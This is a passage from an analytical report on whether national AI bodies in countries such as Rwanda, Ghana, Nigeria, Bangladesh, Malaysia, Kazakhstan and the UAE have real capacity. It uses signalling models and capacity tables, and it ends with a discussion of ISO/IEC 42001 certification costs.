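In Ghana, 28 months passed between the strategy's launch and cabinet approval. Kimumwe dates the strategy to October 2022, which would make the gap a year longer, but he also dates Rwanda's policy to 2019, four years too early. A change of government in January 2025 may explain part of the delay, since new ministers often want to review their predecessors' plans. Meanwhile, the strategy could appear in international lists of AI policies without any cabinet decision backing the Responsible AI Office. No report has been found that the office has since opened.

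Bangladesh has the opposite problem of too many planned institutions. Its seven regulatory bodies would each need a director. If each also needed a lawyer and a finance officer, the government would have to fill 21 posts before hiring any engineers. Chowdhury and Das would prefer one well-funded regulator that began with two or three sectors over several bodies staffed with borrowed officials.

They also want the government to connect its databases first, because the main ones cannot exchange data. This gap would limit even a well-staffed regulator. To check whether an algorithm wrongly denies people welfare payments, an inspector might need to compare tax, identity and benefit records, which would be hard if each ministry stored them differently.

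Bangladesh had a readiness assessment before it released its AI policy, but the policy still proposed far more bodies than the government is likely to be able to staff. UNESCO can point out a shortage of specialists, but it has no power to make a cabinet limit its plans accordingly.

### Nigeria: Google's money and lawyers' doubts

Chowdhury and Das write that a Google report guided Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy and that Google committed $2.1 million to the strategy's development. They cite Just Security, a law and policy journal, for the funding commitment. Google's report recommended a "cloud-first" approach, in which organisations normally rent computing power over the internet instead of buying their own machines. Google had a conflict of interest because it sells such services.

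It is harder to tell whether Google's involvement changed the strategy. Rwanda's policy also plans a government "cloud first" strategy, although the ministry lists no cloud company among its supporters, so Nigerian officials might have chosen the same approach without Google. Drafts from before and after Google became involved would be better evidence of influence. A grant agreement would show what the $2.1 million was for, which matters because paying for training would raise fewer concerns than paying the people who wrote the text.

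Companies can also gain influence after a policy is in place. Rwanda has an agreement with Anthropic covering health, education and the public sector, according to a notice on the website of Rwanda's Ministry of Defence, *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI for health*. Training from a leading developer is useful to a country with few specialists. But officials trained by a company to use its models may find it harder to judge a competitor's offer or to criticise the company. Governments can reduce this risk by publishing such agreements and having someone other than the company pay for tests of its products.

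In *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries*, Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić (2026) studied how Nigerians expect AI rules to work. Between February and June 2024, they invited about 400 lawyers in a WhatsApp group to answer mostly open-ended questions through an online form, and 27 did. In December 2024, seven more lawyers, from fields such as insurance and financial technology, took part in a focus group.

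The lawyers doubted that Nigeria could enforce AI rules. They thought regulators, judges and politicians knew too little about the technology, and one said, "You cannot regulate what you do not understand." They also worried about importing rules without adapting them. A lawyer at a multinational said her employer used its foreign parent's AI policy, which nobody had tailored to Nigeria. Another worked for a financial technology company that depended heavily on AI but had no formal AI policy.

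These findings are useful but limited. Only about 7 per cent of the invited lawyers replied, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. The participants were lawyers giving their impressions, not officials who had tried to carry out an AI policy. They also answered before the 2025 strategy, so the study doesn't show how that strategy has worked. Okoro and colleagues also mention some evidence that Nigeria can enforce technology rules. In 2024 a major bank was fined hundreds of thousands of dollars for breaking data protection law.

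### The capacity test

| Question | Rwanda | Ghana | Nigeria | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Cabinet approval of an AI agency. Founding law: not found. | Strategy approved by cabinet. No Responsible AI Office as of April 2026. | A strategy. Order creating an AI supervisor: not found. | A policy proposing seven bodies. |
| Money spent | About $17 million raised for the Scaling Hub. Spending by the agency: not found. | Not found. | $2.1 million reportedly committed by Google. Spending on implementation: not found. | Not found. |
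| Technical staff in post | Three senior managers. Engineers or evaluators: not found. | Not found. | Not found. | About a dozen seconded officials expected at one body. |
| Published technical output | Ethical guidelines. Evaluation of a named system: not found. | Not found. | Not found. | Not found. |
| Decisions changed | Not found. | Not found. | Not found. | Not found. |

Rwanda is ahead of the others, but mainly because of its work on spreading AI. Its agency is too new for the missing answers to be evidence of decoupling. The Responsible AI Office is more worrying, because it was due by 2024 and no published work by it has been found.

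### Why the documents come first

#### Donors can count documents

One explanation is that donors favour what they can easily count, a point Pritchett and colleagues made about aid in general. A UNESCO official counted ten completed readiness reports and 72 under way (The Mainstream, 2026). UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 national assessments of a different kind, with ten more in progress. Rwanda's own plan uses similar measures, such as the number of professionals trained. One of its intended results is recognition as an African or global leader in AI, measured by Rwanda's place in an international index.

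This fits the account of capability traps, but counting reports is not the same as rewarding them. The evidence would be stronger if governments with an AI policy later received more aid than similar governments without one, but no such comparison has been found. UNESCO also asks about budgets and results, so its staff know the difference between having a strategy and implementing it.

#### Governments have their own aims

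Alternatively, governments may be using donors to get what they already wanted. Rwanda's leaders want the country to be "Africa's AI Lab", hosted a continental AI summit in April 2025 and chose to create the new agency. Ingabire argues that countries that move early will win the industries and the well-paid jobs. A government with these aims would accept free help with a policy, finish the parts that attract investment and leave the supervisory office until later, and Rwanda did roughly that. The World Economic Forum describes its Rwandan centre as combining international ideas with the country's own needs, though the Forum has an interest in presenting its role that way.

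The pattern of funding does not prove this, however. The Gates Foundation wanted to pay for AI tools that people would use, so the hub's growth may reflect the foundation's priorities as much as the government's. If records showed that Rwanda asked for money to staff the Responsible AI Office and a donor refused, that would suggest that the donors were responsible for the gap. Without such records, we can't tell who decided against the office.

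#### Policies can spread without a sponsor

*The Missing Norm Champions* (2026), an abstract for an international relations conference, counts more than 60 countries that have adopted national AI policies since 2016, over two dozen of them in the developing world. It claims that AI agencies and the technology itself spread without any push from international organisations. The timing partly supports this, because UNESCO did not adopt its Recommendation until 2021. But the claim seems too strong for Rwanda, Ghana and Bangladesh, which all worked with both GIZ and UNESCO.

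A weaker version is more plausible, in which a government may decide by itself that it needs an AI policy, perhaps after seeing its neighbours publish theirs, and then ask a donor to help write it. The donor would affect what the policy says and how quickly it is written, but not the decision to have one. Letters or minutes showing who first proposed the policy would settle the question in each country.

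The Rwandan government's own ambitions best explain why it wanted a policy and what it did next. Donors' preferences help explain why there was money for workshops and AI tools but apparently not for inspectors. The evidence on Ghana, Nigeria and Bangladesh is too thin for a similar judgement.

### Paying for skill

#### Long placements

Training usually consists of short courses. For example, about 150 members and staff of Rwanda's parliament spent a day learning the basics of AI in November 2025, according to Cenfri's *Members of Rwandan Parliament receive training on AI*. That is a sensible use of legislators' time, but a day is too short to learn how to evaluate a model.

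A donor could instead pay an experienced evaluator to work inside the Rwandan agency for two years with three local engineers. They would test systems that ministries were already using or about to buy. The visitor would lead the first tests, and the Rwandans would lead in the second year while the visitor checked their work. If the visitor cost $200,000 a year and each engineer $60,000, both invented figures, the total would be

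$$2 \times (200{,}000 + 3 \times 60{,}000) = \$760{,}000$$

or about 4.5 per cent of what the Scaling Hub has raised.

The evidence for this is indirect. Kenya's researchers went from marking answers to designing tasks within months of joining the Network's tests, which suggests that people learn evaluation by doing it with experienced colleagues. But no controlled study of placements in AI evaluation has been found. The engineers might also leave for better pay once trained, so part of their salary could be paid as a bonus for staying a third year.

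#### Payment for results

Payment for results has been tested more rigorously, including in Rwanda. In the 2000s the government began paying health centres extra for each service they provided and for its quality. Paulin Basinga and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet* in 2011, compared these centres with others that received the same amount of extra money without conditions. The share of women giving birth in a health facility rose by 23 per cent relative to the comparison group, and far more young children came for check-ups. But the share of children who were fully vaccinated did not improve, nor did the share of pregnant women who completed four check-ups.

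For AI, a donor could pay the agency for each published evaluation that an outside laboratory reproduced, and again when a ministry published its response. The agency might choose easy tests to earn more, so the donor could pick the systems at random from a list of those the government uses. The list would have to be complete, because ministries could otherwise leave out their most troublesome systems.

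The health centres already employed nurses who knew how to deliver babies, and the payments encouraged them to deliver more. An agency without evaluators has no one who can run a test, so it would earn nothing, however large the reward. Placements would therefore have to come first, and payment for results would begin once the local engineers could run a test themselves.

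## Malaysia, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates: AI bodies as signals to investors and peers

Malaysia, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) all founded prominent AI bodies between September 2025 and July 2026, though none of them is negotiating to join the EU or depends on donors as heavily as Rwanda does. Their governments may have wanted to impress investors, chip suppliers, other governments or their own citizens. Such a body is stronger evidence of real capacity if a government without that capacity would find it hard to set one up.

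### What makes a signal informative

A signal is an action that gives an audience information it cannot observe directly. A company choosing a site for a data centre can look up a country's electricity prices, but it can't easily see whether the country's officials understand AI well enough to write sensible rules. A government can found an AI institute to try to persuade the company that its officials do.

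The economist Michael Spence worked out when this kind of persuasion succeeds in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, employers can't tell which applicants are able, but they can see who has a degree. Able people find studying easier, so a degree costs them less effort. Let $B$ be the reward for appearing able, and let $c_S$ and $c_W$ be the cost of the signal to strong and weak senders. The signal separates the two groups if

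$$c_S < B < c_W$$

When a degree is much harder for less able people to earn, only able people find it worth getting, so employers can infer ability from it even if the course taught nothing useful. If it were equally hard for everyone, both groups would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing about ability from it.

Announcing an AI institute is about as easy for a weak government as for a strong one, since both need only a cabinet decision and a launch event. A published evaluation that an outside laboratory can reproduce comes much closer to meeting Spence's condition, because a competent team could produce one in weeks and a ministry without engineers could not produce one at all. The ministry could pay a foreign laboratory to do the work, but the audience would then learn only that the government had money.

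### When an empty body pays

An audience may also investigate. Suppose a government creates a body that exists only in form, at a cost of $f$, and the audience rewards it with $B$. With probability $p$, someone inspects the body and finds it empty, and the government loses $D$ in reputation and cancelled deals. The empty body pays if

$$B - pD > f$$

With invented values of $B = 10$, $D = 20$ and $f = 1$, this becomes $10 - 20p > 1$, so the empty body has a net benefit when $p$ is below 0.45.

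A working body costs more than an empty one, but the government loses nothing if it is inspected. The government does better with a working body than with an empty one if the working body costs less than $f + pD$, and better than with no body if it costs less than $B$. The table uses the same invented values.

| Chance of inspection ($p$) | Gain from an empty body | A working body is the best choice if it costs less than |
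|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.6 | −3 | 10 |

The model leaves out the direct benefits of testing AI systems, which could justify a working body even if nobody inspected it. The European Commission carries out inspections in countries joining the EU, but nobody does so on behalf of investors.

Audiences also check different things. A data centre company examines land, power and taxes. American export officials want to know whether advanced chips will end up in China, and citizens notice jobs and public services. Only other safety institutes have a strong professional reason to ask whether an institute can run an evaluation. The chance that anyone inspects a country's testing may therefore be low, even if foreigners scrutinise the country in other ways. A new body can also answer awkward questions by saying that it is still hiring, which makes $D$ smaller.

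### Malaysia

Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, launched AI Malaysia Berhad on 28 July 2026. It is a company under the Ministry of Digital and replaces the National AI Office, which the government opened in December 2024 inside an existing agency. The company coordinates AI policy across ministries, drafts governance frameworks and monitors an action plan of 28 initiatives that runs to 2030.

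Anwar's government announced a Malaysian AI Safety Institute on the same day. It was unclear how the two were related, because the launch announcements also gave AI Malaysia the role of a national AI security institute. In October the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told parliament that the government had set up the safety institute together with AI Malaysia, according to the Malaysian news agency Bernama, as relayed by the Egyptian site El Balad. Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026) reports that he told parliament on 24 November that the government was still developing it "under AI Malaysia". The most likely reading is that the institute will be a unit of the company, and that ministers have founded it but not finished building it.

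The institute is supposed to test AI systems, develop evaluation methods and safety standards, and train specialists. It will also do red teaming, which means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. No director, staff list, budget or published test has been found.

As a company, AI Malaysia could offer higher pay than the civil service, an advantage the German proposals sought from the same legal form. It is not known whether AI Malaysia pays engineers more than a ministry would.

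Most of the visible work since July has been on legislation. The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026) reports that a proposed AI Governance Bill would regulate the developers of AI systems and the organisations that deploy them. It would also create a system for reporting AI incidents. The government had hoped to complete the bill by the end of 2026 and now plans to introduce it in parliament early in 2027. Gobind also told parliament that the government was preparing crisis procedures for risks such as children becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots. The institute could usefully test how popular companion chatbots respond, in Malay, to a child in distress.

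#### Malaysia's audiences

The government has said it wants the institute to strengthen public confidence and make Malaysia a regional hub for AI safety and governance. Investors are an obvious audience for the second aim. According to Lowyat.NET's *Gobind: NAIO To Be Officially Institutionalised On 28 July*, the minister announced the launch date while opening a data centre campus for Digital Realty, an American company.

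At the launch, Anwar also offered three months of free AI software to up to 100,000 Malaysians aged 18 to 30 if they first completed courses that include AI safety, as *Govt To Offer Free AI Software Subscriptions To 100,000 Youths* reports.

Malaysia had sent a signal to chip suppliers and Washington a year earlier. In July 2025, when the United States was considering limits on chip sales to Malaysia, the trade ministry began to require permits for anyone sending advanced American AI chips on to other countries. This signal was more informative than a new institute because a government that secretly tolerated smuggling would lose that business by enforcing the rule, and American officials had good reason to check whether Malaysia enforced it.

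### Singapore, the rival hub

Singapore has a long head start over Malaysia as a centre for AI testing. In 2024 it named the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. The centre had been doing research since 2022 with S$50 million of public money, so the institute already had staff. It led the Network's safety tests in ten languages, including Malaysia's national language, Malay, and helped publish the results. Malaysia's own institute has not yet published anything.

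Singapore is also trying to create a market for testing. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, which the government set up to promote AI testing, ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. A company that moves to Singapore can hire evaluators there, which is a more practical reason to call the city a hub than a government's claim that it is one.

This reputation depends little on legal force. Schwab and colleagues found that Singapore addresses all four of the areas they studied, from assessing large-scale risks to reporting serious incidents, but defines general-purpose AI only in non-binding documents.

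Malaysia took about two years to announce an institute of its own, which is slower than would be expected if it had been competing closely with Singapore. Its plans fit competition better than its timing does, since the government promises businesses legal certainty without unnecessary restrictions. Malaysia has also competed very successfully for data centres, with more land and cheaper power than Singapore, so the government may have felt little urgency about testing.

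Because Singapore set up its institute first, Malaysia takes a greater risk if its own does little work. An investor or a foreign institute can ask both countries for their latest evaluation report, and Singapore will have one to show. Malaysia's institute could avoid repeating Singapore's work by testing how models handle Malaysian slang, the mixture of Malay, English, Chinese and Tamil that many people speak, or the indigenous languages of Borneo. Singapore has less reason to study these, and companies selling chatbots in Malaysia would need the results.

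### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev created the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development by decree on 18 September 2025 (Amangeldy, 2026, *AI Regulation And The Ministry Of Artificial Intelligence In Kazakhstan*). The country's AI law followed on 17 November and took effect on 18 January 2026. Mondaq's *The New Artificial Intelligence Law Of The Republic Of Kazakhstan* identifies the ministry as the body responsible for AI under the law.

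The law bans systems that manipulate behaviour, exploit people's vulnerabilities or detect emotions without consent, and it requires labels on synthetic content. Owners of AI systems must manage risks and keep documentation. They can face penalties under the code on administrative offences, for instance if they fail to tell users about synthetic content that could mislead them.

Kazakhstan's law has three risk levels, but it uses them differently from the EU. Mondaq's *The Year Of Digitalisation And AI In Kazakhstan* (2026) explains that owners classify a system by what would happen if it were disrupted. Software that runs a power grid would be high-risk because its failure could cause an emergency. A recruitment tool would probably get a lower rating because an employer could manage for a week without it, even though it might do the most harm when working normally. The EU's AI Act treats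 recruitment as high-risk. Kazakhstan's law bans discriminatory systems, but someone would first have to detect the discrimination.

#### Prestige, chips and training

Tokayev said in September 2025 that he wanted Kazakhstan to become fully digital within three years. Amangeldy says the ministry's mission is to use AI to diversify the economy and improve government and quality of life. These aims are mainly domestic, and they are plausible in an economy that relies on oil and already provides over 90 per cent of its public services online.

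Other governments are an audience too. Kazakhstan's Foreign Ministry and UNESCO's regional office initiated the country's UNESCO readiness assessment, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advances Human-Centered AI With New Law, Governance Program, and UNESCO Assessment* (2026). A government that mainly wanted technical advice would more naturally have left the assessment to the AI ministry. The project also began around the time the law took effect, too late to influence its text. The minister's work abroad also brings the country some prestige, which the local press has noticed (Kemelova, *Kazakh AI Minister Joins World Leaders Shaping AI Governance*, 2026).

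Kazakhstan also wants American chips. In November 2025, during Tokayev's visit to Washington, the country reportedly agreed to buy up to $2 billion worth from Nvidia. Having a ministry and a law may have reassured the Americans, but they probably cared more about Kazakhstan's long borders with Russia and China.

The ministry has started to train officials. About 100 executives joined the first group of the AI Governance 500 programme in January 2026. They are learning to introduce AI into government departments, which is a different skill from testing it.

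Health care would be a good place to start testing. According to The Times Of Central Asia's *AI Regulation*, more than 700 Kazakh health facilities use AI, and a bill on the safety of medical AI passed its first reading in November 2026. Cerebra, a Kazakh system that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, has analysed scans from more than 23,500 patients. An evaluator could compare its readings with the patients' final diagnoses. At a hypothetical error rate of 2 per cent, about 470 patients would have had a misleading result. A published study would show foreign audiences much more than the ministry's existence does, and it would be useful to Kazakh doctors even if no foreigner read it.

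### The United Arab Emirates

On 14 June 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and ruler of Dubai, approved an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority. Its chairman is Omar Al Olama, who became the world's first AI minister in 2017. The authority combines the federal AI office, the digital government section of the telecoms regulator and the UAE Data Office. Dubai Media Office's announcement, *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, lists the authority's purposes as more efficient government, national competitiveness and the country's standing as a global hub for digital innovation.

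#### Does it have enforcement powers?

Accounts of the authority's powers differ. MENA Startup Digest's *UAE's New AI and Data Regulator Raises Compliance Stakes for Businesses* warns companies of possible investigations and penalties. But Mondaq's legal analysis, *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority*, finds that the published mandate deals mainly with federal bodies, and cautions companies against assuming that the authority can already enforce rules against them. *UAE Establishes New Federal Authority for AI and Data*, from the Gulf law firm Al Tamimi, says the authority's importance will depend on powers the government has yet to define. The UAE has no general AI law for the authority to enforce.

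The disagreement probably comes from the Data Office. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) lists the office's powers under the data protection law, including the power to audit and fine companies. The new authority may inherit these powers. However, Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) reports that the Data Office never became fully operational. The data protection law took effect in January 2022, but by June 2026 the government had not issued the detailed regulations needed to apply it.

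A gap of more than four years is too long to explain by the Data Office being new. The office had a legal mandate and the power to impose fines, but companies on the UAE mainland had no working regulator to deal with. Of all the bodies in the three countries, it comes closest to the definition of decoupling.

#### Controls inside government

The UAE may be doing better at supervising its own use of AI. The government wants AI agents to deliver half of federal services within two years. More than 400 officials are responsible for the strategy, and the government plans to train 80,000 staff, according to The National's *UAE unveils AI and data authority to create 'faster and smarter' government* (2026).

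In October 2026 Al Olama described the safeguards at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dubai. Every government AI agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions, and both people and other agents carry out audits. Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) reports that he said officials had reviewed all government services and ruled out automation for about 30 per cent of them because a mistake would be too serious. He also said that no agent may make decisions that affect a person's livelihood.

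If this account is accurate, a risk assessment has changed real decisions, which is the subject of the capacity test's fifth question. But the account comes from the responsible minister, speaking at a conference about trust, and no published list of the excluded services or report of an audit has been found. The rules are less developed elsewhere in government. The Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm reported in August 2026 that a parliamentary report had found no clear national framework for using AI in official statistics.

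#### What foreign companies want to know

Al Olama openly wants better access to technology than other countries have. In Khaleej Times' *Excessive focus on AI regulation can overshadow its practical benefits* (2026), he argues that people should talk less about regulation and more about what AI can do. Khaleej Times' *UAE AI minister Al Olama sees industry consolidating* (2026) reports that he told a summit audience the UAE is "doubling down" on building data centres while politicians elsewhere lose elections over them. The authority therefore looks like a signal that the government will be quick and welcoming, and a reputation for fining companies might weaken that signal.

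This strategy attracts partners. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reports agreements signed in November after the emirate's crown prince met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. But the authority probably had little to do with the UAE's access to American technology, which began earlier and required a harder step. In late 2023 G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, said it was phasing out Chinese hardware, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it the following April. Replacing equipment is expensive, and would have been especially so for a company that planned to keep working with Chinese suppliers. The phase-out therefore fits Spence's condition much better than a new government body does.

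Voters matter less to the UAE's federal government than to Malaysia's, because the UAE holds only limited elections to an advisory council. Public trust still seems to matter. WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026) cites Sheikh Mohammed's remark that trust is a government's most valuable currency.

### The capacity test

| Question | Malaysia | Kazakhstan | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A state company. Order founding the safety institute: not found. | A presidential decree for the ministry and a binding AI law. | Approval by the prime minister. Founding law and powers over companies: not found. |
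| Money spent | Not found. | Not found. | Not found. |
| Technical staff in post | Not found. | About 100 executives in training. AI inspectors or evaluators: not found. | More than 400 officials responsible for the AI agent strategy. Evaluators: not found. |
| Published technical output | Not found. | Evaluation of a named system: not found. | Audits, according to the minister. Published audit: not found. |
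| Decisions changed | Not found. | Not found. | About 30 per cent of services excluded from automation, according to the minister. Supporting document: not found. |

Kazakhstan's AI bodies have the strongest legal basis, and the UAE can make the strongest case that its AI bodies have changed a decision. Malaysia's government is the only one of the three to have promised a dedicated safety institute, but it announced the institute only in July 2026, so a fair judgement would need at least another year.

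### Does money buy capacity?

The UAE can afford almost any specialist it wants, and it has clearly bought the ability to build AI. The state-funded Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released its Falcon language models in 2023, and the city's AI university recruits professors from all over the world. A lack of money therefore can't explain why the same government left its data protection office idle for years.

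The UAE's financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market, have their own data protection laws and commissioners. Morgan Lewis reports that both commissioners enforce those laws by issuing decisions and imposing sanctions. The mainland, by contrast, has lacked a working data regulator.

The signalling model suggests that free zones have more to lose from an inactive regulator. They attract foreign banks and investment firms by offering reliable law. These firms' lawyers would quickly notice if a regulator did nothing, and the firms could move their business to London or Singapore, so both $p$ and $D$ are high. Companies come to the mainland for customers, energy and government contracts, and they have put up with an uncertain data law for years. This is an inference, and there are other possible reasons. The free zones are small, and their English-language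 commercial law makes it easier to hire experienced regulators from abroad.

Hired foreigners should count as technical staff in the capacity test, as officials on loan do, if they can do the work. About nine in ten residents of the UAE are foreign, so excluding them would make little sense. But a foreign evaluator whose right to live in the country depends on her job may hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses a minister. A long-term visa that did not depend on her employer would make her more independent. The government could also pair foreign evaluators with permanent staff and ask those staff to repeat a test unaided after a year or two. If they couldn't, the country would still depend on the foreign evaluators for its capacity.

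Malaysia and Kazakhstan can't outbid Abu Dhabi for famous researchers, but they may not need to. A small evaluation office would cost far less than the data centres and chips that both countries want.

### When a signal binds its sender

A government that founds an AI body for show may later find it hard to keep it symbolic. Once companies rely on the body for advice or approval, they lose money if it doesn't respond. Officials who have built careers in it will lobby for its budget. Meyer and Rowan make a similar point about public commitment.

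In the model, reliance raises $D$. The empty body pays only while

$$p < \frac{B - f}{D}$$

so if $D$ doubled from 20 to 40, the limit would fall from 0.45 to 0.225. Reliance should raise $p$ as well, because every company waiting for a reply is an unpaid inspector.

Each of the three countries has made a promise that could work this way. If Malaysia passes its bill, hospitals and companies will submit incident reports and expect someone to read them. Companies in Kazakhstan have legal duties and will want the ministry to explain them. The UAE's control tower may bind its government most quickly, because departments that run services through AI agents will need it to work every day. Companies that sell AI to the UAE government may also have to meet the authority's standards, and some will then want it to hold their competitors to them too.

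The UAE's data law shows that reliance is not always enough. Morgan Lewis describes prolonged uncertainty for businesses on the mainland, but the government could put off the missing regulations with little consequence, probably because few companies would have moved away over them. Reliance has more effect when the people who depend on a body can take their business elsewhere, as they can in the free zones, or can use a court or an election to force the government to act.

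## Technical standards: adopting ISO/IEC 42001 without auditors or laboratories

Adopting an international AI standard is even easier than founding an institute for show. The best-known such standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023 and describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Peru's national quality institute, Inacal, announced a Peruvian edition in *Primera norma técnica para sistemas de inteligencia artificial en el Perú* (2025) and claimed that it put the country at the forefront of its region. Conformity assessment, the checking that gives a standard its force, is much harder to set up.

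### From an international committee to a national standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the standard. Their members are national standards bodies, and a joint subcommittee called SC 42 drafts their AI standards. A national body can join SC 42 as a participating member, which must vote on drafts, or as an observing member, which can read and comment on them. In December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing members.

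Each participating member has one vote. A final draft passes if at least two-thirds of those voting approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A small country's vote therefore counts as much as a large one's, but experts in working groups write most of the text before the vote, and they need employers who will give them the time. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, an Indian expert was project editor of a standard on big data analytics. However, the bureau's *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* has the note "No further response" beside the names of some others who had offered to help with newer AI standards.

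A country can adopt an international standard that it did not help draft. A national committee reviews the text, and the standards body translates it if necessary and gives it a national number. Most countries change nothing else. Spain published its edition in April 2025, and UNE (2025), the Spanish standards body, declares it identical to the international text. An identical text is useful because a foreign customer then knows exactly what a Spanish company has promised to do, and it limits the work to a translation and some meetings. Few people have reason to object, since a standard is normally voluntary.

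A government can make a standard compulsory by referring to it in a law or a contract. Peru's 2025 decree on AI, issued by the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros, requires public bodies to use the Peruvian edition of ISO/IEC 42001 when they develop AI systems. The decree doesn't explicitly require certification. Because the requirement covers systems that public bodies develop, a ministry that buys a finished product may not have to follow the standard. The government only promotes the standard to companies, although the law firm Osterling includes ISO/IEC standards in its advice on how to comply.

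A legal reference to a standard can also become outdated. In 2007 a Peruvian resolution required public bodies to use that year's national edition of ISO/IEC 17799, an information security standard. ISO renumbered the standard the same year and has revised it since, but the resolution remained until the AI decree repealed it 18 years later. The decree's requirement for public bodies again names a specific edition, the 2025 one. Referring to "the current edition" would avoid the problem.

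### What a certificate covers

An organisation that follows 42001 must set an AI policy, make senior managers responsible for it and assess the risks of its systems, including their effects on people. It must also set measurable objectives, check whether it meets them and correct what goes wrong. Inacal points out that the standard is compatible with ISO 9001 on quality and ISO 27001 on information security, so a company that already follows either one can extend its existing management system.

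A certificate attests that the organisation has such a management system and uses it, not that any particular model is safe. Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers patients' questions. An auditor would ask who is responsible for wrong answers, whether the company has assessed the danger of a mistranslated prescription, and what it did after the last complaint. She would look at records and interview staff, but she would not need to ask the chatbot any medical questions. A certified company could therefore have a worse chatbot than an uncertified competitor that tests carefully but keeps few records.

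A test standard, by contrast, sets out how to measure a product and sometimes the result it must achieve. ISO/IEC TS 4213, for example, describes how to measure the performance of systems that sort things into categories, such as scans with and without a tumour. A standard for the patient chatbot might prescribe 1,000 questions in Spanish and Quechua, marked by two doctors, with a maximum number of dangerous answers. Two competent laboratories should then get similar results, which can't be expected of two companies' risk assessments.

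Singapore's AI Verify toolkit runs technical tests of fairness, robustness and explainability on some kinds of model, and also asks the company to document its procedures. The company can run the software itself and gets a report, but no pass mark. The AI Verify Foundation offers a separate free tool, Project Moonshot, for chatbots and other language models.

Talita Dias reviews these tools in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a 2026 report for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies. Dias reports that Singapore's pilot with specialist testing firms showed the value of testing the whole product in its actual use. An error rate that is tolerable in customer service may be unacceptable in a clinic. This makes it hard to set a single international pass mark. It also partly explains why the management standard came first and spread quickly, since countries can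 agree that a company should assess its risks without agreeing on how many errors are too many.

### Who is allowed to certify?

A certifier, also called a certification body, audits organisations and issues certificates. An accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent and impartial. Accreditation bodies evaluate each other, so a customer in one country can trust a certificate issued in another. According to TRECCERT, a company that certifies individual professionals, the two worldwide associations that organised this system merged in January 2026.

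Accreditors earn this recognition for one kind of certification at a time. In December 2020 IAAC, the association of accreditation bodies in the Americas, recognised Peru's accreditor for accrediting bodies that certify environmental, anti-bribery and workplace safety management systems. To gain recognition for AI, an accreditor has to show that it can judge certifiers of AI management systems, which requires assessors who understand AI.

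A certifier can also seek accreditation abroad. From 2021 to 2024, a company in Lima had accreditation from ONAC, Colombia's accreditation body, to certify anti-bribery systems. The same approach could work for AI, and it would spare a small country from having to accredit one or two certifiers itself.

The first final international standard for the people who audit AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42006, came out in July 2025, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems (ISO, 2025). The added requirements were necessary because certifying AI management is a new market, according to BSI's British edition, *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). Auditors experienced in other fields, such as factory quality, may never have seen a model's training data.

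The contents list in the standard's preview (ISO, 2025) includes auditors' technical competence, conflicts of interest, the use of outside experts, and a compulsory annex on how long an audit must take. The annex probably matters a great deal, because the company under audit chooses and pays the certifier. Without a minimum length, a certifier could win business by offering a two-day audit where a careful one needs six.

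The text of 42006 costs 159 Swiss francs, but finding auditors who meet its requirements is much harder, even in rich countries. In September 2026, only four certifiers in the world had accreditation for 42001 from the joint accreditor of Australia and New Zealand (Lagonsin, 2026, *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*). BSI, the British standards body, which also sells certification, had American, British and Dutch accreditation by March of that year (BSI, 2026). Saudi Arabia has a wealthy government and a large standards organisation, yet that organisation obtained its own 42001 certificate from BSI, a foreign certifier.

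### One company's route to a certificate

Tarvia, the fictional country with two AI evaluators, has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 but has no accredited certifier for it. Suppose a Tarvian company with 20 employees sells software that ranks job applicants, and a large European employer asks it for a certificate.

The text of ISO/IEC 42001 is easy to get. Peru's standards body, Inacal, lets people consult its edition in an online reading room. A company adopting the standard then spends several months listing its AI systems, assessing their risks and assigning responsibilities. It must also audit itself and have its managers review the results before an external auditor comes in. For a small company, the main expense may be the time of an engineer who would otherwise be improving the product.

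Next the company needs a certifier. IRAM, Argentina's standards body, offers 42001 certification (*¿Buscás gestionar la inteligencia artificial (IA) de forma responsable y confiable?*, 2026), as do multinational certifiers. The company has to check that the certifier's accreditation covers 42001 specifically. The European employer could reject a certificate from an unaccredited certifier, which might cost less and look just as good.

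The certifier first reviews the company's documents and then visits to see whether staff follow them. If it finds serious failings, the company must correct them before it gets the certificate. Certificates normally last three years, with shorter follow-up audits in the second and third years. No published price for a 42001 audit has been found, so the figures below are invented. They are based on a local auditor costing $500 a day and a foreign one costing $1,200 a day plus $3,000 for each trip.

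| Cost over three years | Local auditor | Foreign auditor |
|---|---|---|
| First audit, six days | $3,000 | $7,200 |
| Two follow-up audits, two days each | $2,000 | $4,800 |
| Three trips | $0 | $9,000 |
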